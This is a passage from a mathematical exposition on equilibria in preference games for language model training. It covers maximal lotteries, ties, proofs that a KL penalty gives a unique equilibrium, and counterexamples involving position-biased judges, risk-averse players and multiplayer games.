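Brandl also calculates how likely each set of responses is to be the support when the margins are random. He assumes that the game almost surely has a unique maximal lottery, and that reversing the results of all comparisons between any group of responses and the rest gives an equally likely game. Independent margins from a normal distribution centred on zero satisfy both assumptions. With n responses, each of the 2^(n−1) sets of odd size then has probability 2^−(n−1) of being the support, and every set of even size has probability zero.

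The first case is a maximal lottery that uses all n responses, with n odd. The margin table then has determinant zero, so there is a nonzero list of weights, one per response, for which the weighted sum of margins against every response is zero. This list is almost surely unique up to scaling and has no zero entries. Reversing the comparisons between a group of responses and the rest flips the signs of the group's entries relative to the others, so all 2^n sign patterns are equally likely. A list and its negative count as the same solution, which leaves 2^(n−1) possibilities, and only the one whose entries all have the same sign gives a policy.

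For a smaller support of k responses, the same reasoning gives a probability of 2^−(k−1) that these responses have a maximal lottery among themselves that uses them all. That lottery must also beat each of the n − k other responses, which by symmetry has probability 2^−(n−k). The product is again 2^−(n−1).

In a random game with three responses, each response has a 1/4 probability of being the Condorcet winner, and the probability that all three form a cycle is also 1/4. With 21 responses, the equilibrium's support contains 10.5 responses on average, and there is almost never a Condorcet winner.

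Human preferences are much less random. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker simulated voters with strict preferences and found an average support size below four for up to 21 alternatives. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, cite simulations of 15 voters in which a Condorcet winner existed 98 per cent of the time with three alternatives and 59 per cent with 50. The formula therefore poorly predicts how many responses a maximal lottery would mix for real preferences. The result about odd supports applies whenever the maximal lottery is unique, even if preferences do not follow the random model.

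### Are the exceptions negligible?

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig show that games with several maximal lotteries are rare in a topological sense. They describe an electorate by the fraction of voters who hold each ranking, and prove that the electorates with several maximal lotteries form a nowhere dense set. This means that every open region of electorates contains a smaller open region in which each electorate has only one maximal lottery.

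The proof has two parts. First, every electorate is arbitrarily close to others that an odd number of voters could produce, and these have a unique maximal lottery by the theorem on odd margins. For example, an even split between two responses is close to a 501–500 split among 1,001 voters. Second, if an electorate has a unique maximal lottery, so does every electorate close enough to it. *Is Having a Unique Equilibrium Robust?* shows that this second property can fail in games with more than two players, where a small change in the payoffs can give a game with one Nash equilibrium several.

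The determinant criterion shows that the exceptional margin tables have probability zero when the margins have a continuous distribution, which does not follow from their being nowhere dense. The determinant of each even-sized group is then nonzero with probability one, and there are only finitely many groups. Brandl and Brandt (2021) accordingly call these tables negligible in *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making*.

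Infinitely many equilibria are not typical when margins are drawn from a continuous distribution, although Chen and colleagues, writing about language models, describe them as typical of general preference matrices. Their description fits the games they analyse better, because they assume that some equilibrium uses every response, and such an equilibrium cannot be unique when the number of responses is even. This assumption is strong. Under Brandl's random model, a game with 21 responses satisfies it with probability about one in a million, and a game with an even number of responses satisfies it with probability zero.

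Whether multiplicity is negligible for language models depends on whether their margins behave like draws from a continuous distribution. They might not, for at least three reasons.

One cause is duplication, since a language model can express the same answer in many ways and graders may have no preference between two wordings. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, if all the responses in a group have the same relation to each response outside it, a maximal lottery gives the group the same total probability that a single response would have in its place. It divides this probability within the group according to a maximal lottery of the group alone. Suppose that y₁ in the three-response cycle comes in three wordings that all tie. The wordings share a probability of 1/3, and every way of dividing it gives a maximal lottery. The equilibrium therefore determines how often the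 model gives each answer but not how it words y₁. If one wording beats the other two, even with probability 0.51, it gets the whole 1/3. Paraphrases are thus likely to be a common cause of multiple equilibria, but this is mostly harmless unless the wordings differ in something that the graders ignore and the trainers care about.

Panels with an even number of graders can also leave the content of the answer undetermined. If ten graders choose independently between two responses and each is equally likely to choose either, they split 5–5 about 25 per cent of the time. Even if each grader has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the first response, the panel ties about 20 per cent of the time. With two graders who rank all the responses strictly, the maximal lottery is unique only if both have the same favourite. Each grader's favourite at worst ties 1–1 with any other response, so if the favourites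 differ, always giving either one is a maximal lottery. With ten responses and independent random rankings, the favourites differ 90 per cent of the time. Adding a third grader with a strict ranking always makes the maximal lottery unique. The nearby electorates in the density proof are not available to a panel of two, which can't split 501–500.

A tie can mean either that people are indifferent or that they are divided. If half the population wants the model to answer a sensitive question and the other half wants it to refuse, the margin is zero, just as it is between two paraphrases of the same answer. A model that always answers and a model that always refuses can then both be equilibria, although half the population objects to each.

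The third source of ties is a grader that only separates right answers from wrong ones, as an automatic checker for mathematics or code does. If a correct answer always beats an incorrect one, and two correct or two incorrect answers tie, then every policy that gives only correct answers is a maximal lottery. For a problem with a thousand correct solutions, the set of maximal lotteries has 999 dimensions. It includes both a policy that always gives the same correct solution and one that gives all thousand with equal probability. A grader that scores answers from 1 to 10 has the same effect whenever several answers share the highest score.

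In Nash learning from human feedback, the margins usually come from a trained preference model, whose outputs vary continuously and seldom equal exactly 1/2 for two different texts, so most exact ties become near-ties. The maximal lottery is then usually unique, but small errors in the preference model can determine which policy it is. When exact ties leave several maximal lotteries, a KL penalty with small τ instead selects a policy near the one with the smallest KL divergence from the reference.

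## How the KL penalty leaves one equilibrium

Suppose that every pair of responses ties. Each player wins half its comparisons whatever it does, so without the penalty every pair of policies is an equilibrium. With the penalty, the first player's payoff is

1/2 − τKL(π||μ) + τKL(π'||μ),

and a player can influence only its own penalty. The penalty is zero at μ and positive everywhere else, so both players choose μ, and (μ, μ) is the only equilibrium. This is true for every positive τ, however small.

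The penalty also determines how the equilibrium divides probability between responses that win equally often against every opponent. The exponential formula for the best response gives two such responses, a and b, probabilities in the ratio μ(a) to μ(b). In the cycle where y₁ came in three tied wordings, the wordings now keep the proportions they have under the reference policy.

The four-response game has multiple equilibria without any tied responses, so a general proof of uniqueness has to rely on the shape of the penalty.

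### The penalty of a mixture

A function is strictly convex if its value at a mixture of two different points is always below the weighted average of its values at those points. To show that KL(π||μ) is strictly convex in π, take two different policies π₁ and π₂ within the support of μ, and let m be their midpoint, which gives each response the average of its two probabilities. In the difference between the average penalty and the penalty of m, the terms with log μ(y) cancel, which leaves

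½KL(π₁||μ) + ½KL(π₂||μ) − KL(m||μ) = ½KL(π₁||m) + ½KL(π₂||m).

The right-hand side, denoted J, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is positive because neither policy equals m. The same calculation with unequal weights covers all other mixtures. It uses no derivatives, and it still works when some probabilities are zero, because m is positive wherever π₁ or π₂ is.

J does not depend on μ, so mixing two given policies brings the divergence below their average by the same amount for any reference. In the four-response game, the two maximal lotteries (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0) and (1/4, 1/2, 0, 1/4) have divergences of 0.288 and 0.347 from a uniform reference, an average of 0.317. Their midpoint has a divergence of 0.104. A player facing either lottery wins half the time whatever it plays, so once there is a penalty, it does better with the midpoint than with either lottery, and neither lottery is an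 equilibrium policy.

### Why two equilibria cannot coexist

The same idea works for every preference function. Suppose that the regularized game has two equilibria, (π₁, π₁') and (π₂, π₂'), where the players may use different policies. With V for the first player's regularized payoff,

V(π₁, π₁') ≤ V(π₁, π₂') ≤ V(π₂, π₂') ≤ V(π₂, π₁') ≤ V(π₁, π₁').

The first and third inequalities hold because the second player's equilibrium policy minimizes V against its opponent. The second and fourth hold because the first player's equilibrium policy maximizes V against its opponent. The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all the payoffs in it are equal.

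Against π₁', then, π₁ and π₂ earn the same payoff, and no policy earns more. But if π₁ and π₂ differed, their midpoint m would earn more. The preference term is linear, so m's win rate is the average of theirs, while its penalty is lower than their average penalty by τJ. This is a contradiction, so π₁ = π₂. The same argument with the signs reversed gives π₁' = π₂'.

The argument doesn't require both players to use the same policy, so it rules out asymmetric equilibria too. The existence proof gives an equilibrium in which both players use the same policy π*, so (π*, π*) is the only equilibrium.

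Ye and colleagues instead derive the symmetry from uniqueness, using the fact that swapping the players' policies in an equilibrium also gives an equilibrium. (In the printed proof, the second player's penalty has a minus sign where it needs a plus, but the argument is sound once this is corrected.) This argument requires uniqueness. If a and b tie and there is no penalty, there can be an equilibrium in which one player always answers a and the other always answers b, and swapping their policies gives a different equilibrium.

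### A proof by cancellation

The exponential formula gives a second proof, which shows more clearly what antisymmetry contributes. Suppose that π₁ and π₂ are both equilibrium policies of the symmetric kind, so that each is the best response to itself. For every response in the support of μ,

log π₁(y) = log μ(y) + P(y ≻ π₁)/τ − log Z₁,

log π₂(y) = log μ(y) + P(y ≻ π₂)/τ − log Z₂.

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the reference policy:

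log(π₁(y)/π₂(y)) = [P(y ≻ π₁) − P(y ≻ π₂)]/τ − log(Z₁/Z₂).

Now multiply both sides by π₁(y) − π₂(y) and add up over all responses. The term with Z₁ and Z₂ is the same for every response, and the differences π₁(y) − π₂(y) add up to zero, so it vanishes. The left-hand side becomes KL(π₁||π₂) + KL(π₂||π₁), and the equation is

KL(π₁||π₂) + KL(π₂||π₁) = [P(π₁ ≻ π₁) − P(π₁ ≻ π₂) − P(π₂ ≻ π₁) + P(π₂ ≻ π₂)]/τ.

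A policy wins half its comparisons with itself, so the first and last terms in the bracket add up to 1. By antisymmetry, the two middle terms add up to −1, so the right-hand side is zero. Neither divergence can be negative, so both are zero and π₁ = π₂.

The preferences cancel because a change in the opponent's policy never makes the same change more attractive for the player. In the three-response cycle, suppose the opponent moves probability 0.4 from y₃ to y₁. The win rates of y₁ and y₃ both rise by 0.067, and that of y₂ falls by 0.133, so the player has no new reason to follow the opponent from y₃ to y₁. Games where two players gain by matching each other, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on, are not constant-sum. In these games, each player's move does give the other a reason to follow, and several equilibria can survive a small penalty.

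Multiplying the equation by τ gives τ times the sum of the two divergences on one side and zero on the other. If τ is positive, the two policies must be equal, but if τ = 0, the equation holds for any two policies, which is why the proof needs the penalty.

This calculation covers only equilibria in which both players use the same policy. For the general case, suppose (π, π') is an equilibrium. Then (π', π) is one too. The chain of inequalities in the midpoint proof shows that equilibrium policies are interchangeable, so (π, π) and (π', π') are also equilibria. The calculation then gives π = π'.

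### What a deviation costs

The identity that proved the best-response formula gives uniqueness even faster. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) uses the same identity to prove that a related game, in which one player commits to a policy before the other replies, has a unique equilibrium. Here, if the opponent plays π*, the identity becomes

V(π, π*) = 1/2 − τKL(π||π*).

A player who switches from π* to another policy therefore loses exactly τ times that policy's divergence from π*. Any equilibrium policy must earn at least 1/2 against every opponent, including π*, so its divergence from π* must be zero.

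In the earlier two-response example with τ = 0.5, a player who always answers y₁ has a divergence of log(1/0.599) = 0.513 from the equilibrium policy, so its payoff is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.513 = 0.243.

### The proof by Munos and colleagues, line by line

Munos and colleagues attribute uniqueness to strict convexity and prove uniqueness using Rosen's condition for concave games. Their proof, given below for a single prompt, handles both players at once.

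With the opponent's penalty dropped, as in their existence proof, they write the two policies as one long list, (π, π'), and define v(π, π') as the list of each player's payoff gradients, meaning the rates at which its payoff changes as it raises the probability of each response. For the first player, the entry for response y is

P(y ≻ π') − τ log(π(y)/μ(y)) − τ,

and the second player's entry has π and π' exchanged. The paper prints the final constant as −1 instead of −τ. This makes no difference, because the proof uses only differences between gradients, in which the constant cancels.

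The next line expresses equilibrium as an inequality. No small change of policy can raise a player's payoff at an equilibrium. If e is the long list for an equilibrium and f is the list for any other pair of policies, then

v(e) · (e − f) ≥ 0,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The paper prints this with ≤, which would be correct if v held the gradients of losses instead of payoffs. *DICE* (2026), on coordination among several language models, states the condition for payoffs with the correct sign.

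Rosen's condition, strict monotonicity, concerns any two pairs of policies e and f:

(v(e) − v(f)) · (e − f) ≤ 0, with equality only if e = f.

In a game with one player and one variable, this condition would mean that the slope of the payoff always falls as the variable rises, so the payoff has at most one peak. With two players, it also limits how strongly one player's policy can affect the other's incentives.

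To check the condition, Munos and colleagues take e = (π₁, π₁') and f = (π₂, π₂') and expand the product. Eight preference terms appear. The four that compare policies from the same pair, such as P(π₁ ≻ π₁') and P(π₁' ≻ π₁), have a plus sign and add up to 2. The four that compare policies across the pairs, such as P(π₁ ≻ π₂') and P(π₂' ≻ π₁), have a minus sign and also add up to 2. What remains is

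−τ[KL(π₁||π₂) + KL(π₂||π₁) + KL(π₁'||π₂') + KL(π₂'||π₁')],

which is negative unless the two pairs are identical.

The paper's last step uses Rosen's theorem. If e and f are both equilibria, the equilibrium inequality holds at e with f as the alternative, and at f with e as the alternative. Adding the two inequalities gives (v(e) − v(f)) · (e − f) ≥ 0. Strict monotonicity makes this quantity negative unless e = f, so the equilibria are the same. If the equilibrium inequality had ≤ instead, the sum would be at most zero, which would not contradict strict monotonicity. *Equilibrium and Pricing in Consumer Networks with Nonlinear Utilities* (2026) applies the same general argument to consumers who influence one another's purchases.

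### Policies that give a response zero probability

The proof is incomplete until it shows that no equilibrium contains a policy that gives zero probability to a response in the support of μ. The gradient does not exist at such a policy, because it contains −τ log(π(y)/μ(y)), which grows without limit as π(y) approaches zero. Some of the divergences in the final expression may be infinite there too.

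Suppose that one did, with π(y) = 0 and μ(y) > 0. Let the player move a small probability ε to y and scale down its other probabilities by a factor of 1 − ε. Its win rate falls by at most ε. Its divergence from μ changes by

ε log(ε/μ(y)) − εKL(π||μ) + (1 − ε) log(1 − ε).

The last two terms are never positive, so the divergence falls by at least ε log(μ(y)/ε). The player's payoff therefore changes by at least

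ε[τ log(μ(y)/ε) − 1],

which is positive whenever ε is less than μ(y) exp(−1/τ). With τ = 0.1 and μ(y) = 0.01, for example, any ε below about 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ is an improvement. The player can gain by changing its policy, so the pair was not an equilibrium.

Every equilibrium policy therefore gives positive probability to the whole support of μ. The gradients exist at both equilibria, and the last step of the proof uses them only there, so the proof is complete. The exponential formula for the best response leads to the same conclusion.

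The problem at zero also determines which general theorems apply. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) proves uniqueness for preference games with a broad class of penalties, but it requires the penalty to have a continuous gradient even at policies with zero probabilities, which excludes KL. *NashPG* (2025), which presents a training method for two-player zero-sum games, requires a gradient only where all probabilities are positive, so its framework allows KL. The midpoint proof avoids the problem because it uses no gradients.

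### Other penalties

The midpoint proof uses only one property of KL, its strict convexity. Any other strictly convex penalty R(π) therefore leaves at most one equilibrium, and an equilibrium exists if R is also continuous on the set of permitted policies. Adding a convex penalty to a strictly convex one also leaves at most one equilibrium, because the sum is strictly convex.

A convex penalty does not guarantee a unique equilibrium. A penalty of zero is convex, and it leaves the original game with all its equilibria. A less trivial example is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences |π(y) − μ(y)|. Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer y₁ to y₂, μ is uniform, and we subtract 0.2 times this distance from each player's payoff. Raising the probability of y₁ above 1/2 then increases the preference term and the penalty by the same amount, so every policy that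 gives y₁ a probability of at least 1/2 is an equilibrium policy. In *RSPO*, Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) define a game with a general penalty that they call convex, but their claim of uniqueness requires strict convexity.

Lee and colleagues assume that the penalty is strongly convex. This means that the penalty of a mixture of two policies, with weights α and 1 − α, is below the weighted average of their penalties by at least kα(1 − α)D²/2, where k is a positive constant and D is the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' probabilities. KL satisfies this with k = 1.

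Their argument needs no gradients. Compare π* with a mixture that puts weight α on some other policy π and the rest on π*. Against an opponent who plays π*, the mixture earns at most 1/2, because π* is a best response to itself. Strong convexity gives the mixture at least the weighted average of the two payoffs plus τkα(1 − α)D²/2. Dividing by α and letting it shrink to zero gives

V(π, π*) ≤ 1/2 − τkD²/2.

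Lee and colleagues apply this reasoning to the gap between a policy's worst-case payoff and 1/2. Their lemma has D where the proof gives D², which the rest of their analysis uses. They show that, in their preference model, the gap grows only with the square of the error in the estimated preferences. Without strong convexity, their method gives a bound proportional to the error, which is weaker when the error is small.

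The table compares five penalties when both players use only responses in the support of μ. In the formulas, r(y) is the probability that y beats the opponent's response, and c is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

| Penalty | Always one equilibrium? | Positive probability for the whole support of μ? | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π\|\|μ) | Yes | Yes | μ(y) exp(r(y)/τ)/Z |
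| KL(μ\|\|π) | Yes | Yes | τμ(y)/(c − r(y)) |
| Chi-squared, Σ(π − μ)²/μ | Yes | No | μ(y)(1 + (r(y) − c)/(2τ)), or 0 if this is negative |
| Squared distance, ½Σ(π − μ)² | Yes | No | μ(y) + (r(y) − c)/τ, or 0 if this is negative |
| Total variation | No | No | May not be unique |

KL(π||μ) has two advantages over most of the alternatives. It guarantees that every response in the support of μ keeps positive probability, and it gives an explicit formula for the best response, since Z is an ordinary sum. The next three penalties in the table require solving an equation for c. Lee and colleagues observe that earlier analyses of how fast such games can be learned rely on the explicit formula and so apply only to KL.

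Full support is not always desirable. Ma and colleagues use preference games to decide which language models perform best on a given prompt, and count every model with positive equilibrium probability as a winner. A KL penalty would make every model in the support of the reference a winner. They suggest a squared penalty, which can give poor models a probability of exactly zero, plus a linear term for the cost of running each model. In the 70 per cent example with a uniform reference, a player under the squared penalty in the table always answers y₁ when τ is 0.2 or less, whereas a KL penalty with τ = 0.2 gives y₁ a probability of 0.73.

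KL(μ||π) guarantees a unique equilibrium only if the players keep to the support of μ. Outside the support, the penalty depends only on the total probability a policy puts there, not on how that probability is divided. Suppose that μ gives y₀ probability 1, that a and b each beat y₀ with probability 0.9, and that a and b tie. With τ = 0.1, each player in equilibrium gives y₀ a probability of 0.25 and may divide the other 0.75 between a and b in any way, so the game has infinitely many equilibria. KL(π||μ) prevents this because it is infinite for any policy that gives a or b positive probability.

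Tests on language models suggest that the choice of penalty also affects the responses a trained model gives. Tang and colleagues trained models by self-play with several penalties and found that a stronger KL(μ||π) penalty shortened the responses, while KL(π||μ) raised the raw win rate. A combination of the two worked best for Mistral-7B, raising its length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 28.5 per cent without a penalty to 35.4 per cent. The combined penalty is strictly convex on the support of μ, so the game it defines there still has exactly one equilibrium.

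## Games where the KL penalty does not guarantee uniqueness

Suppose two players each choose one of two responses, and both get 1 if they match and 0 if they differ. From each player's payoff, subtract τ times the KL divergence of its policy from a uniform policy μ. As in the regularized preference game, each player's payoff is strictly concave in its own policy, so each has exactly one best response to any opponent policy, but this game can still have three equilibria.

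If the opponent gives y₁ probability q, then y₁ earns q and y₂ earns 1 − q, so the best response gives y₁ probability 1/(1 + exp(−(2q − 1)/τ)). This rises with q, so the players cannot be in equilibrium with different probabilities: the one facing the higher probability would have to use the higher probability itself. Every equilibrium therefore solves

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(2p − 1)/τ)).

One solution is always p = 1/2. The right-hand side is steepest there, with slope 1/(2τ). If τ is at least 1/2, the slope never exceeds 1, so there is no other solution. If τ is below 1/2, there are two more solutions, one on each side of 1/2. At τ = 0.25, the three solutions are about 0.02, 0.5 and 0.98.

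At the outer two equilibria, the players match 96 per cent of the time and each gets a payoff of 0.81 after the penalty, compared with 0.5 at the middle equilibrium. Where training ends depends on where it starts. At τ = 0.25, if p starts at 0.51 and is repeatedly replaced with its best response, it rises above 0.97 in eight rounds, while a start at 0.49 takes it below 0.03.

### How far the total payoff can vary

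The coordination game lacks a constant sum, since the players earn 2 between them if they match and 0 if they do not. The cancellation proof for the preference game shows how much this matters. Let S(y, y') be the total that the players earn, before penalties, when the first answers y and the second answers y'. If (π₁, π₁') and (π₂, π₂') are both equilibria, the same calculation for both players gives

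τ[KL(π₁||π₂) + KL(π₂||π₁) + KL(π₁'||π₂') + KL(π₂'||π₁')] = Σ (π₁(y) − π₂(y)) S(y, y') (π₁'(y') − π₂'(y')),

summed over all pairs (y, y'). If S is constant, the right-hand side is zero and the equilibria are the same.

Otherwise, let w be the difference between the largest and smallest values of S. Let D be the sum of the absolute differences between π₁ and π₂, and D' the same for π₁' and π₂'. The right-hand side is at most wDD'/2, which is at most w(D² + D'²)/4. By Pinsker's inequality, the divergence between two different policies is greater than half the square of the sum of their absolute differences, so the left-hand side is greater than τ(D² + D'²) unless the equilibria coincide. Two different equilibria can therefore exist only if τ < w/4.

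In the coordination game, w is 2 and the rule gives the exact threshold, 1/2. In other games, the rule can be stricter than necessary. For example, if a trainer penalizes each player for the length of its own response, the total payoff varies, but neither player can affect the other's penalty. Adding the other player's length penalty to each player's payoff makes the total constant again without changing either player's best response, just as with the KL penalties.

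### Judges that favour one position

The judge is often a language model, and its choice can depend on the order of the responses. Let Q(y, y') be the probability that it picks y when y comes first. Antisymmetry would require Q(y, y') + Q(y', y) = 1.

An order effect can remove the constant sum, depending on how the payoffs are calculated. If the first player's response always comes first, the players earn Q(y, y') and 1 − Q(y, y'), which add up to 1. The KL penalty still guarantees a unique equilibrium in this case, although the players may use different policies and the value need not be 1/2. If a training program instead puts each player's own response first when it calculates that player's payoff, the players earn Q(y, y') and Q(y', y). Their total can vary from pair to pair, so the penalty may no longer guarantee uniqueness.

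For example, suppose a judge picks the first response 70 per cent of the time if the two are identical and 50 per cent of the time if they differ. With two possible responses, players scored this way earn a total of 1.4 if they match and 1 if they do not. This is the coordination game on a smaller scale, with a threshold of τ = 0.1. At τ = 0.05 its equilibria are again about 0.02, 0.5 and 0.98, although the judge has no preference between the responses.

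If the judge favoured the first position equally for every pair, the total would still be constant. With real judges, the bias varies between pairs, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey, notes that it is strongest when the two responses are close in quality. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 language models as judges. They showed each model every pair in both orders and switched off built-in reasoning where a model had it. On the MT-Bench benchmark, the share of verdicts for the first position differed from one half by amounts ranging from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B.

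A small average can hide larger effects on particular pairs. Norman and colleagues tested 16 judges for consistency. Swapping the order changed a median of 9 per cent of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17 per cent on the harder JudgeBench. The rate rose from 13 to 38 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more consistent on JudgeBench. Repeating a comparison in the same order does not remove the bias. Qwen 3 8B was the most biased judge, yet its test–retest reliability was 0.992.

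Judges of video can have the same bias. In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a language model compared human-edited videos with AI-edited ones. The human version won 55.6 per cent of comparisons when it came first and 20.2 per cent when it came second. If there were no ties, the AI version won 79.8 per cent when it came first, so the two first-position win rates add up to 1.354.

Averaging the two orders restores the constant sum:

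P(y ≻ y') = ½[Q(y, y') + 1 − Q(y', y)].

Swapping y and y' turns this into 1 − P(y ≻ y'), whatever the bias. In the video example, the human version's averaged win rate is 37.9 per cent. In the two-response example, every averaged preference is 1/2 and the only equilibrium is μ. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) queries both orders for this reason, after finding that between 25 and 76 per cent of verdicts from three small models did not reverse when the order was swapped. Choosing the order at random for each comparison has the same effect on average and needs only one query.

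Averaging does not make the judge more accurate. If a judge always picks the first response of a pair, the average is exactly 1/2, so averaging turns position bias into ties. *DIAL* (2026) describes an alternative that includes display order as a variable in a Bradley–Terry model. Removing the estimated order effect also restores antisymmetry, but such a model cannot represent cyclic preferences.

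### Players with different preference models

A game can also lack a constant sum when each player uses a different antisymmetric preference model. Suppose the first player's model contains the usual three-response cycle and the second player's model reverses every preference. If the first player answers y₁ and the second answers y₂, each wins with probability 2/3 under its own model. Any change that raises one player's win rate raises the other's by the same amount, so their interests coincide.

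With a uniform μ and τ = 0.05, this game has an equilibrium in which the first player answers y₁ and the second answers y₂, each about 96 per cent of the time. Shifting both players' answers one or two places round the cycle gives two more equilibria, and the pair of uniform policies is a fourth. Each player wins about 65 per cent of comparisons under its own preference model in the first three equilibria, and 50 per cent in the fourth.

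If the probabilities the two models assign to any comparison differ by at most ε, the total payoff lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The game then has exactly one equilibrium for every positive τ at or above ε/2. For example, if two separately trained models differ by at most 0.02, the game has exactly one equilibrium when τ is at least 0.01.

### Players who dislike risk

Players who share a preference model may still care about more than their average win rate. Horwitz and colleagues let each player value a response by a risk measure of its results against the opponent's policy, such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen fraction of the worst results. They aimed to avoid policies that usually win but sometimes fail badly. In their safety tests, a policy won a comparison only if its response was both preferred and safer. On the worst eighth of a random sample of prompts,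 their best risk-trained policy won 37.1 per cent of comparisons, against 27.1 per cent for the same method without a risk measure.

With risk measures, the players' values no longer add up to a constant. Suppose both players value responses by the worst half of their results. If every comparison is even, each player's value is 1/2 and the total is 1. If each player is instead certain to win half the comparisons and certain to lose the other half, both values are 0 and the total is 0.

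Horwitz and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of risk measures, both players still have the same best-response formula, so a trainer can look for an equilibrium using a single policy. This shows that the game is symmetric, but not that its equilibrium is unique, since the coordination game is symmetric too. One of their theorems nevertheless states that the equilibrium is unique for every positive τ.

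The ring of four responses is a counterexample. Let each response beat the next with probability 0.7 and tie with the one opposite, and let μ be uniform. Suppose the opponent gives y₁ and y₃ a total probability of s, divided equally, and divides the rest equally between y₂ and y₄. Against this opponent, y₁ ties with probability s and otherwise faces a response it beats or one it loses to, with equal probability. The average over the worst half of these results is 0.5 − 0.2(1 − s). By the same reasoning, y₃ has the same value, while y₂ and y₄ each have the value 0.5 − 0.2s. In equilibrium,

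s = 1/(1 + exp(−0.2(2s − 1)/τ)).

At τ = 0.05, s can be about 0.02, 0.5 or 0.98. Risk-averse players gain by settling on the same pair of opposite responses, because those responses always tie. Without the risk measure, all four responses would be equally good against these policies, and only s = 0.5 would remain.

Another theorem in the same paper gives a condition that prevents this. The risk measure can make responses more attractive as the opponent uses them more, and the equilibrium is unique if the strength of this effect is less than τ/2. For entropic risk, which values a response at −(1/λ) log of the average of exp(−λ × win probability), the condition holds when λ is below a limit that is roughly proportional to τ and falls with the square of the spread in win rates. When the condition fails, Horwitz and colleagues expect training to cycle in general.

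Their explicit limit for CVaR needs correction. It compares the square of the margins with τ, but halving τ and every margin leaves the best responses unchanged, so a valid limit can depend only on the ratio of the margins to τ.

### More than two players

With three players, a constant sum no longer guarantees uniqueness. Suppose each player answers a or b, and a judge picks the answer that most of them gave, then chooses the winner at random from the players who gave it. The winning probabilities always add up to 1. If both opponents answer a with probability q, answering a wins more often than answering b by (2q − 1)/3. An equilibrium in which all three use the same policy therefore solves

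p = 1/(1 + exp(−(2p − 1)/(3τ))).

There are three solutions whenever τ is below 1/6. At τ = 1/12 they are once more about 0.02, 0.5 and 0.98.

*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies games of this general kind, in which a shared preference model compares one response with a group of others and every player's objective includes a KL penalty. Its uniqueness lemma shows that, given the current policies, the loss function for the next update has only one minimizer. The lemma does not show that the game has only one equilibrium. The paper also states, without proof, that all players use the same policy in equilibrium because the game is symmetric.

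Wu and colleagues base their convergence result on general results about no-regret learning, in which a player's average payoff approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. In a two-player constant-sum game, the average policies then approach a Nash equilibrium. With more players, no-regret learning in general leads only to weaker kinds of equilibrium, in which the players' choices may be correlated. The update they analyse also has no term for the reference policy, so it is not designed to find the equilibrium of the regularized game.

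A stronger result holds if each player's payoff is its average two-way win rate against the others, which is the quantity in their update. The preferences then cancel for every pair of players, as in the two-player proof, so the regularized game has exactly one equilibrium for any number of players. In that equilibrium, every player uses π*, the equilibrium policy of the two-player game. If everyone else uses π*, the average win rate of y is still P(y ≻ π*), so π* remains the best response to itself.

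Wu and colleagues also train players with different preference models. They acknowledge that the game is then no longer constant-sum and that their convergence guarantee does not apply. The reversed cycle shows that the equilibrium can also fail to be unique, even with two players.

### A penalty on one player only

Suppose a trainer wants a model that stays close to μ but performs well against an unrestricted opponent. The KL penalty then applies only to the first player, whose payoff is P(π ≻ π') − τKL(π||μ). The second player receives 1 minus this amount, so the game is constant-sum, and an equilibrium still exists by Sion's theorem.

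The midpoint argument shows that the first player's equilibrium policy is unique, because the argument requires strict convexity only in the policy whose uniqueness is being proved. It does not apply to the second player, whose payoff is linear in its own policy. If all responses tie, the first player uses μ in equilibrium and the second can use any policy.

The second player can also have several equilibrium policies when no responses tie. In the four-response game without ties, let the reference policy μ be the midpoint of the maximal lotteries (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0) and (1/4, 1/2, 0, 1/4). The first player then uses μ in equilibrium, which incurs no KL penalty and wins against every response with probability 1/2. The second player can use any maximal lottery, since each gives the first player no reason to move away from μ. This non-uniqueness does not matter to a trainer who keeps only the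 first player's policy.

Penalizing only the first player can lower its payoff without changing its policy. In the two-response example where 70 per cent of people prefer y₁, with a uniform μ and τ = 0.5, the first player uses (0.599, 0.401) whether or not the second player is penalized. An unpenalized second player always chooses y₁, so the first player's payoff after its penalty is 0.41, compared with 0.5 when both players are penalized.

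### A leader and a follower

Letting one player respond to the other's actual answer can remove the coordination problem. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (October 2026) describes a game in which one language model, the leader, answers a prompt, and a second, the follower, reads that answer before giving its own. The leader tries to minimize the disagreement among several preference models about which answer is better, and the follower tries to maximize it. The game is meant to find comparisons that need more human labels.

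The paper's theorem covers any payoff u(y, y') that the follower maximizes and the leader minimizes, so it does not require antisymmetry. With finitely many prompts and responses, an equilibrium exists even if the penalty weights are zero. If both weights are positive and both reference policies have full support, the equilibrium is unique.

Solving the game backwards shows why. For a fixed prompt, once the leader has answered y, the follower faces an ordinary choice with a KL penalty, and its only best response is

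ω(y' | y) = μ_F(y' | y) exp(u(y, y')/τ_F) / Z(y),

where μ_F is its reference policy, τ_F its penalty weight and Z(y) the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The follower's payoff after its penalty is then τ_F log Z(y). The leader therefore knows the cost of each possible answer, and its only best policy is proportional to μ_L(y) exp(−τ_F log Z(y)/τ_L), where μ_L and τ_L are its own reference policy and penalty weight. If τ_F is zero, the follower may have several equally good responses. If τ_L is zero, several answers may be equally good for the leader.

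The backward argument does not depend on the players having opposite interests. If the follower in the coordination game sees the leader's answer, it matches that answer 98 per cent of the time at τ = 0.25. Both answers are then equally good for the leader, so it stays at the uniform μ, and the game has only one equilibrium. If the follower saw the leader's policy but not its answer, the leader would do better to favour one answer heavily. It could favour either one, so the equilibrium would not be unique.

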